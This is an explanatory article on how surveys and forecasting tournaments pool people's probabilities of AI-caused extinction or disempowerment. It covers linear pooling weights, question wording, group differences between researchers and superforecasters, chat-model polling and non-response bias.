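# Whose probabilities count in pooled estimates of AI catastrophe

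## What is a pooled estimate of AI catastrophe?

A pooled estimate of AI catastrophe is a single probability, computed from several people's answers, that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Researchers collect the answers in a survey or forecasting tournament and usually average them. Journalists and policymakers quote the average as what "experts" or "AI researchers" believe. Different groups give very different answers, so the average depends a good deal on who is asked.

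The average combines a set of credences. A credence is one person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) opens with three epidemiologists who study the spread of polio. Their credences that polio will be gone by 2030 are 20%, 60% and 70%.

A credence in an event that can happen at most once cannot be a frequency, because there are no past Earths in which to count catastrophes. (Arbital's *Probability interpretations* gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election, to which a strict frequentist, for whom probabilities are long-run frequencies, cannot formally assign a probability.) Someone who states 10% is reporting their own confidence, meaning they are about as sure of the event as of drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that such a number describes the state of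 the believer rather than the world, and that the theory of credences requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another.

That is a weak demand, and the evidence does not add much to it. Lohn (2026), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that experts fall back on best guesses because there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk. He compares this to knowing only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and answering "one in three" reduces that range to a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the conclusion stated in their title, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Averaging only partly answers them, because it cancels errors that point in different directions but not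 an error that all the forecasters share.

### Where "p(doom)" comes from

The popular name for a credence in AI catastrophe is p(doom), where "p" stands for probability. The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, in which the programmer Tim Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He was teasing doomsday prophets in general, and his comment was not about AI.

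Crouse (2025), in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, recalls that the term p(doom) caught on among LessWrong's readers and AI researchers as shorthand and something of a dark joke. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly of the risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, disliked the term. He had spent two decades asking people to stop swapping made-up "AI timelines" at parties, and in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complained that they had started swapping p(doom) instead.

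In September 2026 the term reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, many from people who had never heard anyone put a number on the risk of extinction. Axios adds that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but passengers would refuse to board a plane if its maker gave them the same figure for a crash.

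### The linear pool and its constituency

Suppose that n people hold credences p1, p2, ..., pn in the same event. The linear pool combines them into one number:

P = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ... + wn·pn

Each w is the weight on one person's probability. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, illustrate the rule with a climate panel whose three members assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a given rise in temperature. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.5. If the first expert's weight is 0.8 and the others' are 0.1 each, it is 0.36.

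The formula also covers an extreme case, which Dietrich and List call an "expert rule" or a "dictatorship", where one person has weight one, everybody else has weight zero, and the pool is just that person's credence. Leaving a person out of any pool is the same as giving them weight zero. For example, suppose a survey has 1,000 replies, each with a weight of one thousandth. If we extend the sum to all eight billion people alive and give everyone who did not reply weight zero, the weights still sum to one and P does not change.

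So every pool has a constituency, the set of people whose credences enter it, and everyone else gets zero weight. No weighting is neutral. Even a simple average gives equal weight to the people who answered and none to those who didn't. That may be a good choice, but it needs a reason, like any other set of weights.

What counts as a reason to include or weight someone's estimate depends on what the pool is for. Dietrich and List distinguish epistemic grounds, on which the pooled number should track the truth and reflect the evidence, from procedural grounds, on which it should represent the group's members fairly. These goals can conflict when some members are more reliable than others, because tracking the truth favors giving reliable members more weight, while fair representation may require weighting everyone equally. Many disagreements about who belongs in a pool of AI risk estimates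 arise because people want the pool to serve different purposes.

Dietrich and List also think that linear pooling can be defended well on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones, even when more competent people get more weight. The procedural defence rests on a theorem about cases with more than two possible states of the world. In these cases, linear pools are the only rules that preserve unanimous opinions and make the pooled probability of an event depend only on people's credences in that event. The epistemic objection is that these rules may fail to incorporate the information behind people's opinions.

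One alternative is the geometric pool, which raises each credence to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that the probabilities of the event and its negation sum to one. The two pools can differ considerably when probabilities are low. For three equally weighted credences of 1%, 10% and 30%, the linear pool is 13.7% and the geometric pool is about 7.3%. Surveys on AI risk mostly report plain averages and medians, though, so the linear pool is more useful to understand first.

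### What stands behind a published figure

Any published pooled estimate depends on five choices: the event, the time horizon, the sampling frame (the list from which the organisers draw the people they invite), the weights, and the summary statistic. The best-known survey in the field, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), illustrates all five. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley.

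The survey defined the catastrophe as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome. A second, apparently narrower version asked about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing it. A third used the first version's wording but added a 100-year limit; the other two had no time limit. The survey sampled from a list of people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. Every reply had equal weight, and people who were not on the list or did not reply had no influence on the result. Answers to the 100-year version have a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%, so the pooled estimate depends on whether one reports the mean or the median.

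Estimates of catastrophe can also differ in what they assume has already happened. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King 2024) lists some of the things people mean by the term, including that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after artificial general intelligence arrives, if it arrives, and the same for superintelligence. The conditional probabilities can be far higher than the unconditional ones. Someone who gives a 50% chance that such a system arrives this century, and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone, has an unconditional probability of 10% for the century, assuming that weaker AI would not kill everyone anyway. Both 20% and 10% are honest answers to "what's your p(doom)?".

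The outcome varies as much as the conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of human control over society. Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to extinction, Hubinger's figure to extinction within ten years, and the 25% of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to things going "really, really badly". An average of these three figures would not be the probability of any specific outcome.

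Three events cause most of the confusion in surveys and tournaments:

- Literal extinction: no human being is left alive.
- Extinction or permanent disempowerment: either everyone dies, or people survive but lose control of their future for good.
- The death of more than 10% of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. Survivors may recover completely.

Literal extinction falls inside both of the broader events, so a consistent person cannot give it a higher probability than either of them. But neither of the broader events contains the other. A war fought with AI-designed pathogens might kill a billion people and leave the rest in charge of a damaged world, which counts as the death of more than 10% of humanity and not as disempowerment. An AI takeover might kill almost nobody and still be permanent. (Whether a comfortable life under such rule is "similarly severe" to extinction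 is something that the AI Impacts wording leaves each respondent to decide.)

Suppose someone assigns a 2% probability to extinction, 1% to a permanent takeover that also kills more than a tenth of humanity, 6% to a permanent takeover without mass death, and 3% to mass death followed by recovery. Their probability of catastrophe is then 2% if the term means extinction, 9% if it means extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 6% if it means the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Two organisers could interview this person and publish figures that differ by a factor of four and a half only because they defined catastrophe differently.

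### Pools over mixed groups

Now fix the event and the horizon, and suppose that the constituency mixes several kinds of people. Put each person in exactly one group. Add up the weights of the people in group g and call the total Wg, the group's share. Then take the group's own mean, mg, in which each member counts in proportion to their weight:

mg = the sum, over the members of g, of (wi / Wg)·pi

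Multiply mg by Wg. The Wg cancels, and what remains is exactly the part of the original sum that came from that group. Do this for all k groups and add up:

P = W1·m1 + W2·m2 + ... + Wk·mk

The pool equals each group's mean times its share of the weight, summed over the groups. Nothing else about the groups matters: their size, their seniority and the spread of opinion inside them affect P only through the means and the shares. (This works for averages. Nobody can reconstruct the median of a mixed group from the groups' medians.)

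Take three invented groups whose means are 1%, 10% and 30%, and pool them under two sets of shares.

| Group | Mean | Share, first set | Contribution | Share, second set | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| B | 10% | 0.3 | 3.0% | 0.3 | 3.0% |
| C | 30% | 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 18.0% |
| Pool | | 1.0 | 6.6% | 1.0 | 21.1% |

The pooled estimate more than tripled even though nobody changed an answer. Moving a tenth of the total weight from group A to group C adds 2.9 percentage points, because the groups' means differ by 29 points. Other shares would give any figure from 1% to 30%. Refining the estimate within a single group has much less effect here. If better scoring within group A doubled its mean to 2%, the pooled estimate under the first set of shares would rise from 6.6% to 7.2%.

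Organisers seldom choose the shares directly. When every reply counts equally, each group's share depends on how many of its members reply, so 600 replies from A, 300 from B and 100 from C produce the first set of shares. If the organisers then write to more people in group C and get 200 replies instead of 100, the pooled estimate rises to 8.7%. The organisers may have meant to improve the sample, and perhaps they did, but they also changed the weights.

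Four populations supply nearly all of the credences that people pool on this subject:

- Machine learning researchers are, here, people who publish at the leading machine learning and AI venues, whatever their interest in safety.
- Safety researchers study severe risks from AI, or try to reduce them, for a living.
- Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on questions that have nothing to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks in the summer of 2022, found large disagreements between generalist forecasters and specialists in the risks.
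- The public is everybody, and pollsters reach it through general population samples.

These populations overlap. Many safety researchers publish at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers, and all of them are members of the public. Anyone who pools several populations has to decide which group such a person belongs to, since a safety researcher included in two groups would be counted twice.

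## What do different groups say when asked?

In surveys about catastrophe, the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters in 2022 and 25%, about 66 times higher, among 59 leading figures in work on existential risk in February 2026. Part of the gap is real disagreement, but the two groups also answered different questions. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, while the second group estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. Their answers would therefore differ even if they agreed about everything.

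### The figures, group by group

Machine learning researchers have the longest survey record. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of a survey that had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The organisers collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

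The median's rise from 5% to 10% in about a year probably doesn't mean that researchers doubled their estimates, since the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. Grace and colleagues found that this share was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. In December 2024 it was 51% across three wordings combined. A modest shift in opinion is enough to produce the jump, and so is a modest change in who replied, since the two rounds drew on different years' lists of authors.

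The 2016 figure comes from a different question. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point, and then spread 100% over five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. These add up to 80%, and medians need not sum to 100% because the median respondent usually differs from one outcome to another. An extremely bad outcome could also be something short of extinction, and the answers don't show what each respondent had in mind.

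The 59 safety leaders were due to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, and nobody went below 5%. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", without specifying AI as the cause. One respondent explained that most of their probability came from the downstream effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. An AI-caused catastrophe can't be more likely than the same catastrophe from any cause, so this group's median for AI can't be higher than 25%.

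The Forecasting Research Institute has twice surveyed several groups at once. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them AI specialists, forecast a range of disasters, debated online for months, and revised their numbers. The superforecasters' final median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

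The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which periodically sends new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

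The last study, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers in between. Much of the resulting paper, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concerns which actors are exposed to AI risks and who ought to deal with them. Newspapers reported a 10% probability from the study, which according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* is the chance of more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, within five years if nobody introduces further safeguards. An AI failure as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would count even if nobody died.

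| Group | Asked | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2016 | 352 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence, e.g. extinction | None | 5% | – |
| Machine learning researchers | 2022 | 738 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | None | 5% | – |
| Machine learning researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 | Same as in 2022 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
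| Machine learning researchers | December 2024 | Part of 1,489 over three wordings | Same as in 2022 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 89 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| XPT AI specialists | 2022 | Part of 80 experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | – |
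| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 89 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% | – |
| XPT AI specialists | 2022 | Part of 80 experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% | – |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | – | AI-related death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | – | AI-related death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% | – |
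| MIT Delphi experts | Reported in 2026 | 272 | AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Five years | 10% (group figure) | – |

The figure of 10% appears three times in the table, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the groups agree, because each estimated a different event. Machine learning researchers gave 10% to human extinction or loss of control, with no deadline. LEAP's experts gave it to more than 800 million deaths by 2100 if progress is very fast. The MIT panel gave it to a disaster by about 2031 that could be purely financial.

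### How much the wording does

In 2023, AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to different respondents from the same list of authors, which is the cleanest way to measure the effect of wording. Its *FAQ* covers four versions, with a median answer of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

The median for the narrower version, about a loss of human control over AI, is twice the median for the general one. Every scenario that fits the narrower version also fits the general one, so a consistent person can't give the narrower one a higher probability. No respondent contradicted themselves, because the two versions went to different people, but the group's answers were inconsistent. The likely reason is that people find an outcome more probable once somebody has told them how it might come about, which is an old finding from the psychology of judgment.

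A deadline made much less difference. With the 100-year limit that AI Impacts added to one version in 2023, the mean was 14.4% instead of 16.2%, and the median was still 5%. Either researchers think that most of the danger falls within this century or so, or they did not pay much attention to the horizon. (The second possibility is uncomfortable for anybody who wants to compare a 2100 forecast with an open-ended one.)

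Answers differ more when the question asks for something other than a probability. According to Portfolio's account of the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely worried about the spread of false information, including deepfakes, over the next thirty years, and 46% were that worried about very powerful AI with badly set goals. Half of the same researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about what they expect to see next year. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that half of AI researchers see a serious chance of doom or that 3% worry most about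 it.

In the XPT, the same participants forecast both human extinction and the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so their answers show how much the choice of event changes the estimate. Superforecasters' median probability for deaths on that scale was 5.6 times their median for extinction, and AI specialists' median was four times as high.

### How much the population does

The XPT figures also show how the groups differ on the same event. The specialists' median probability was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI-caused extinction and 5.6 times theirs for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, describes the difference in the tournament as roughly an order of magnitude, which slightly overstates it.

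The choice of group and the choice of event have effects of about the same size, and the effects multiply. The specialists' 12% for mass death is about 32 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Switching from superforecasters to specialists on extinction raises the estimate by a factor of 7.9, and then widening the event to mass death raises it by a factor of 4. If the event is widened first, each change raises the estimate by a factor of 5.6. A reader who attributed the whole 32 to disagreement between the groups would overstate that disagreement by a factor of four or more.

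There are limits to what a ratio like 7.9 means. It compares the middle person in one group with the middle person in the other, and both groups contained people far from the middle: across the tournament's experts and superforecasters, the middle 90% of nonzero answers on AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%. And it measures how far the groups differ without explaining why. Specialists may know more about AI, or people who already feared AI may have been likelier to become specialists, or superforecasters may have a habit of answering low on anything unprecedented. (A later study by the same institute found 20% against 0.12% on one shared question, but its organisers had chosen the two sides for their opposing views.)

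Superforecasters don't give lower probabilities than experts on every question either. In LEAP's ninth wave, superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Superforecasters seem to expect many accidents but think it very hard to kill everyone, rather than seeing less danger from AI overall.

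The word "expert" also covers different groups. In 2022, the XPT's AI specialists put 12% on AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and they were free to assume any pace of progress. Four years later, LEAP's median expert put 10% on nearly the same event, despite being told to assume very fast progress, which is a more dangerous scenario. A difference in the kinds of experts on the two panels is a simpler explanation than a general decline in worry, because the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts became, if anything, slightly more worried over part of that time.

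*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5% and its median fell in the 40% to 60% band. The mean among researchers surveyed in 2023 was 16.2%. The probable causes the paper lists for this gap include a self-selected audience, a different population, an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", answers in bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Any of these could account for a good part of the 34-point gap, and the survey's design doesn't allow their effects to be separated.

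The comparison between the safety leaders and everyone else has the same problem, because the leaders' 25% covers every cause, not only AI. LEAP's median expert attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Applied to the 25%, those shares would leave about 17% or about 8% for AI. AI's share of the leaders' estimate is probably higher, because asteroids and ordinary wars that kill a tenth of humanity seldom threaten to kill or permanently disempower the rest. Finding out would require asking the leaders how much of the 25% they attribute to AI.

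### What people assume about the speed of progress

Two people who agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be can still disagree about when anybody will build it. LEAP's organisers separated these beliefs by describing two worlds and asking for a forecast in each. In the slow world, AI by 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

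| By the year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Estimates of the risk over the century differ by a factor of five depending on the assumed speed of AI progress, nearly as much as superforecasters and specialists differed in the XPT. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten politicians into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

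Most surveys leave respondents to make their own assumptions about how fast AI will progress, so two groups' answers may differ partly because they expect powerful AI at different times. The safety leaders' median year for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, which they took to mean AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. The machine learning researchers' median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, in December 2024, was 2042. These are different milestones, but the safety leaders expect powerful AI sooner. Ordinary people seem to expect slower progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of LEAP's forecasts.

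The gap in dates may explain little of the gap in risk. Among the safety leaders, people who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in dates therefore account for around 6% of the variation in risk estimates within that group (the square of −0.25 is about 0.06). Similarly, between 2016 and 2023 the researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047, while their median probability of the worst outcomes stayed at 5%.

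LEAP's fivefold effect is compatible with this, because its questions have deadlines. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, seventy years of exposure to it fall before 2100, and if it arrives in 2080, only twenty do. A question with no deadline covers catastrophe at any date, so earlier arrival changes the answer only for people who think haste makes the technology itself more dangerous. A group that expects powerful AI late will therefore give low answers to a 2100 question even if it thinks AI is very dangerous.

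LEAP's two columns can't be combined into one unconditional forecast using the 23% from an earlier LEAP report, because that figure is not the probability of rapid progress. It is the average expert's forecast of the share of panel members who will say in 2030 that the rapid scenario is the closest match. The report had appeared to give it as a probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute reworded the report after criticism from readers, which is recorded in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. Treating the 23% as a probability, and counting everything else as slow progress, would give 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8% by 2100.

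Experts can give the same expected share of votes and mean different things. One might see a 23% chance that rapid progress happens and everybody recognises it. Another might be certain of an ambiguous outcome that 23% of the panel will call rapid. For the second expert, the chance of the scenario LEAP describes could be close to zero, and the right combined figure would be nearer 2% than 3.8%. LEAP's conditional forecasts are better left as conditionals, which readers can multiply by their own probability of rapid progress.

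### Two hundred and forty-one language models

Researchers can also add respondents very easily by polling chat models. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, word for word, to chat models from 33 developers, and kept 241 models for analysis. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers for a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

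At default settings, the models' answers had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the 1,321 researchers who were asked the same question in 2023 varied more. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was 23.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the models. Loss of control over AI was the chosen cause in 88% of the models' answers.

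The models' answers agree closely, but Kauk warns against treating them as a survey. He thinks they are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to respond. Some support for this comes from the models' explanations, 18% of which referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. The question and its published results may also have been in the training data. Kauk adds that a model's output is not a belief, so the 10% is not a credence in the way a person's answer is.

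The models' median equals the researchers' median from December 2024, but the models are unlikely to have copied that figure. AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, and half of the models came out before 5 March of that year. They would have had many other 10% estimates to draw on, including Hinton's lower bound and the 2023 median for loss of control.

Agreement among 241 respondents is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Models trained on much of the same text are like 241 people who have all read the same newspaper article, and pooling their estimates reproduces what the article said. Kauk found that newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones (a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5), without giving higher estimates on average. More shared text and similar training methods would be expected to produce this pattern, though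 he notes that it would also fit newer models having better information about their own capabilities.

He found two patterns that simple copying would not obviously produce. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to 13.2% at $16. The upper end of the interval was also 2.7 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium, while the best guess barely changed. He treats both patterns as associations only, because price is a rough stand-in for capability and reasoning settings differ between providers.

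Pooling the models with the 2023 researchers and weighting every answer equally would give the models about 15% of the weight and lower the mean from 16.2% to 15.3%. If the models' answers derive from published estimates, the pool would count some researchers twice, once through their own answers and once through the models'. Kauk proposes testing how much of the models' 10% figure comes from published estimates by withholding those estimates from a model's training data and asking it again.

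## Who is invited to answer, and who replies?

Kauk could get an estimate from a chat model whenever he asked, but people often don't reply. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to machine learning researchers at 18,459 working email addresses, and about 15,700 of them never replied. Neither they nor the people AI Impacts didn't contact have any weight in the published averages.

The sampling frame is the list of people a survey's organisers can invite, and those people then choose whether to answer. If those who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, the result has non-response bias. Better pay or another reminder may persuade more people on the list to answer, but neither reaches people who aren't on it.

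### Who gets onto the list

For AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 92% of them. The 2022 survey had used only a random half of the people who published at NeurIPS and ICML. Adding the other venues seems to have made little difference, since the 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

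With a list like this, nobody at AI Impacts decides who is an expert, and anyone else could compile the same names. But publishing a paper is a poor stand-in for knowing about catastrophic risk, and some people who know a lot about the newest systems don't publish. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the December 2024 round cautioned that researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, are probably underrepresented in the sample because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

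It is hard to say whether their absence raises or lowers the result. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released twelve. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the series, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of these companies, puts the chance of human extinction at roughly a half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say. Members of safety teams are also over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

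The pool of people invited may also leave out those who doubt AI's potential. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Somebody who thought in 2015 that neural networks were a dead end probably went to work on something else. Optimism about AI's potential could push risk estimates either way, because a person who expects AI to become very powerful has more reason to fear it than a person who expects progress to stall.

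Author lists also contain mistakes. In December 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, who made up 23% of the replies, leaving 1,580. If mistaken invitations were equally common among people who didn't reply, the response rate among the intended researchers was still about 10%. If people invited by mistake replied less often, which seems likely, the true rate was somewhat higher.

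### How AI Impacts tries to get replies

The organisers know that a survey openly about extinction would attract people who worry about extinction, so their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it included the organisers' names and some of their affiliations, and it linked to earlier rounds of the survey, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

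For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts sent an advance notice and at least four reminders, and offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. To decide whether to pay, it shuffled the email list, offered money to the first 1,003 addresses and none to the next 1,003, and found a clearly higher response rate in the paid group. Payment also helps reduce bias because it gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to take part, though it probably works better on doctoral students than on well-paid engineers.

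In 2023, 15% of those invited replied. That is below the median response rate of 26% in Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which Grace and colleagues cite, but above the roughly 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the organization, also points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger than hers and had a 4% response rate. She adds that O'Donovan's team chose the survey population by a method that is not transparent, apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. Grace is comparing a competitor's survey with her own, but readers can check these points.

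The response rate matters less than people tend to assume. Let r be the share of invited people who reply, R the average answer among them, and N the average that everyone else would have given. The average over all invited people is r·R + (1 − r)·N. Subtract this from R, and the error in the published figure is:

R − [r·R + (1 − r)·N] = (1 − r)·(R − N)

Suppose respondents' estimates are on average 10 points higher than non-respondents' would have been. The published mean is then 9 points too high at a 10% response rate, 8.5 points too high at 15%, and 4 points too high at 60%. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% hardly helps. The bias depends mostly on the gap between respondents and non-respondents, which nobody observes. A survey with a 4% response rate could be nearly unbiased if people ignored it for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

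### Do worried people reply more often?

Critics say that the researchers who reply to these surveys differ from those who don't. When AI Impacts announced its 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. She pointed out that the medical journals *JAMA* and *BMJ* ask for response rates above 60% and 65%. She also mentioned a computer science professor, sympathetic to worries about AI, who felt that the results did not match colleagues' opinions.

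Lilly suggested writing to fewer people and paying them more, for example 4,000 people at $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate, which Lilly found hard to believe. Grace also asked why impressions gathered from acquaintances should be less biased than a survey. That is a fair question, because a professor's acquaintances are also a sample, and one with no documented sampling frame.

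Grace answers more fully in the *FAQ* with a series of checks, mostly on the 2023 data. Some of these checks can rule out much more than others.

About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. These rates would be lower if unconcerned researchers had quit when extinction came up. Grace also works out a worst case, in which the least concerned 5% all left early and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the last extinction question. The true medians for the two sets of extinction questions would then be at about the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the answers she has, and both are still 5%.

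The people who dropped out partway can't explain the result, but roughly 15% of those who looked at the questions left before answering any. On a separate 2023 question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. So of every 100 people who looked at the survey, 85 answered and about 49 gave 5% or more. If the other 15 would all have given less than 5%, the share falls to 49% and the median to just below 5%. All 15 are very unlikely to have been sceptics, particularly since people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction first appears on the third.

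**Safety researchers.** Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a handful of people wrote to make sure that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly every safety researcher should fall in that group. Their answers could have had little effect on the median. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5%. Even if everyone in the 10.3% did so, removing them would leave 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or more.

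Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought, meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median on the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among people who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought. People who had barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to register alarm about it. This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that the 5% comes from committed worriers.

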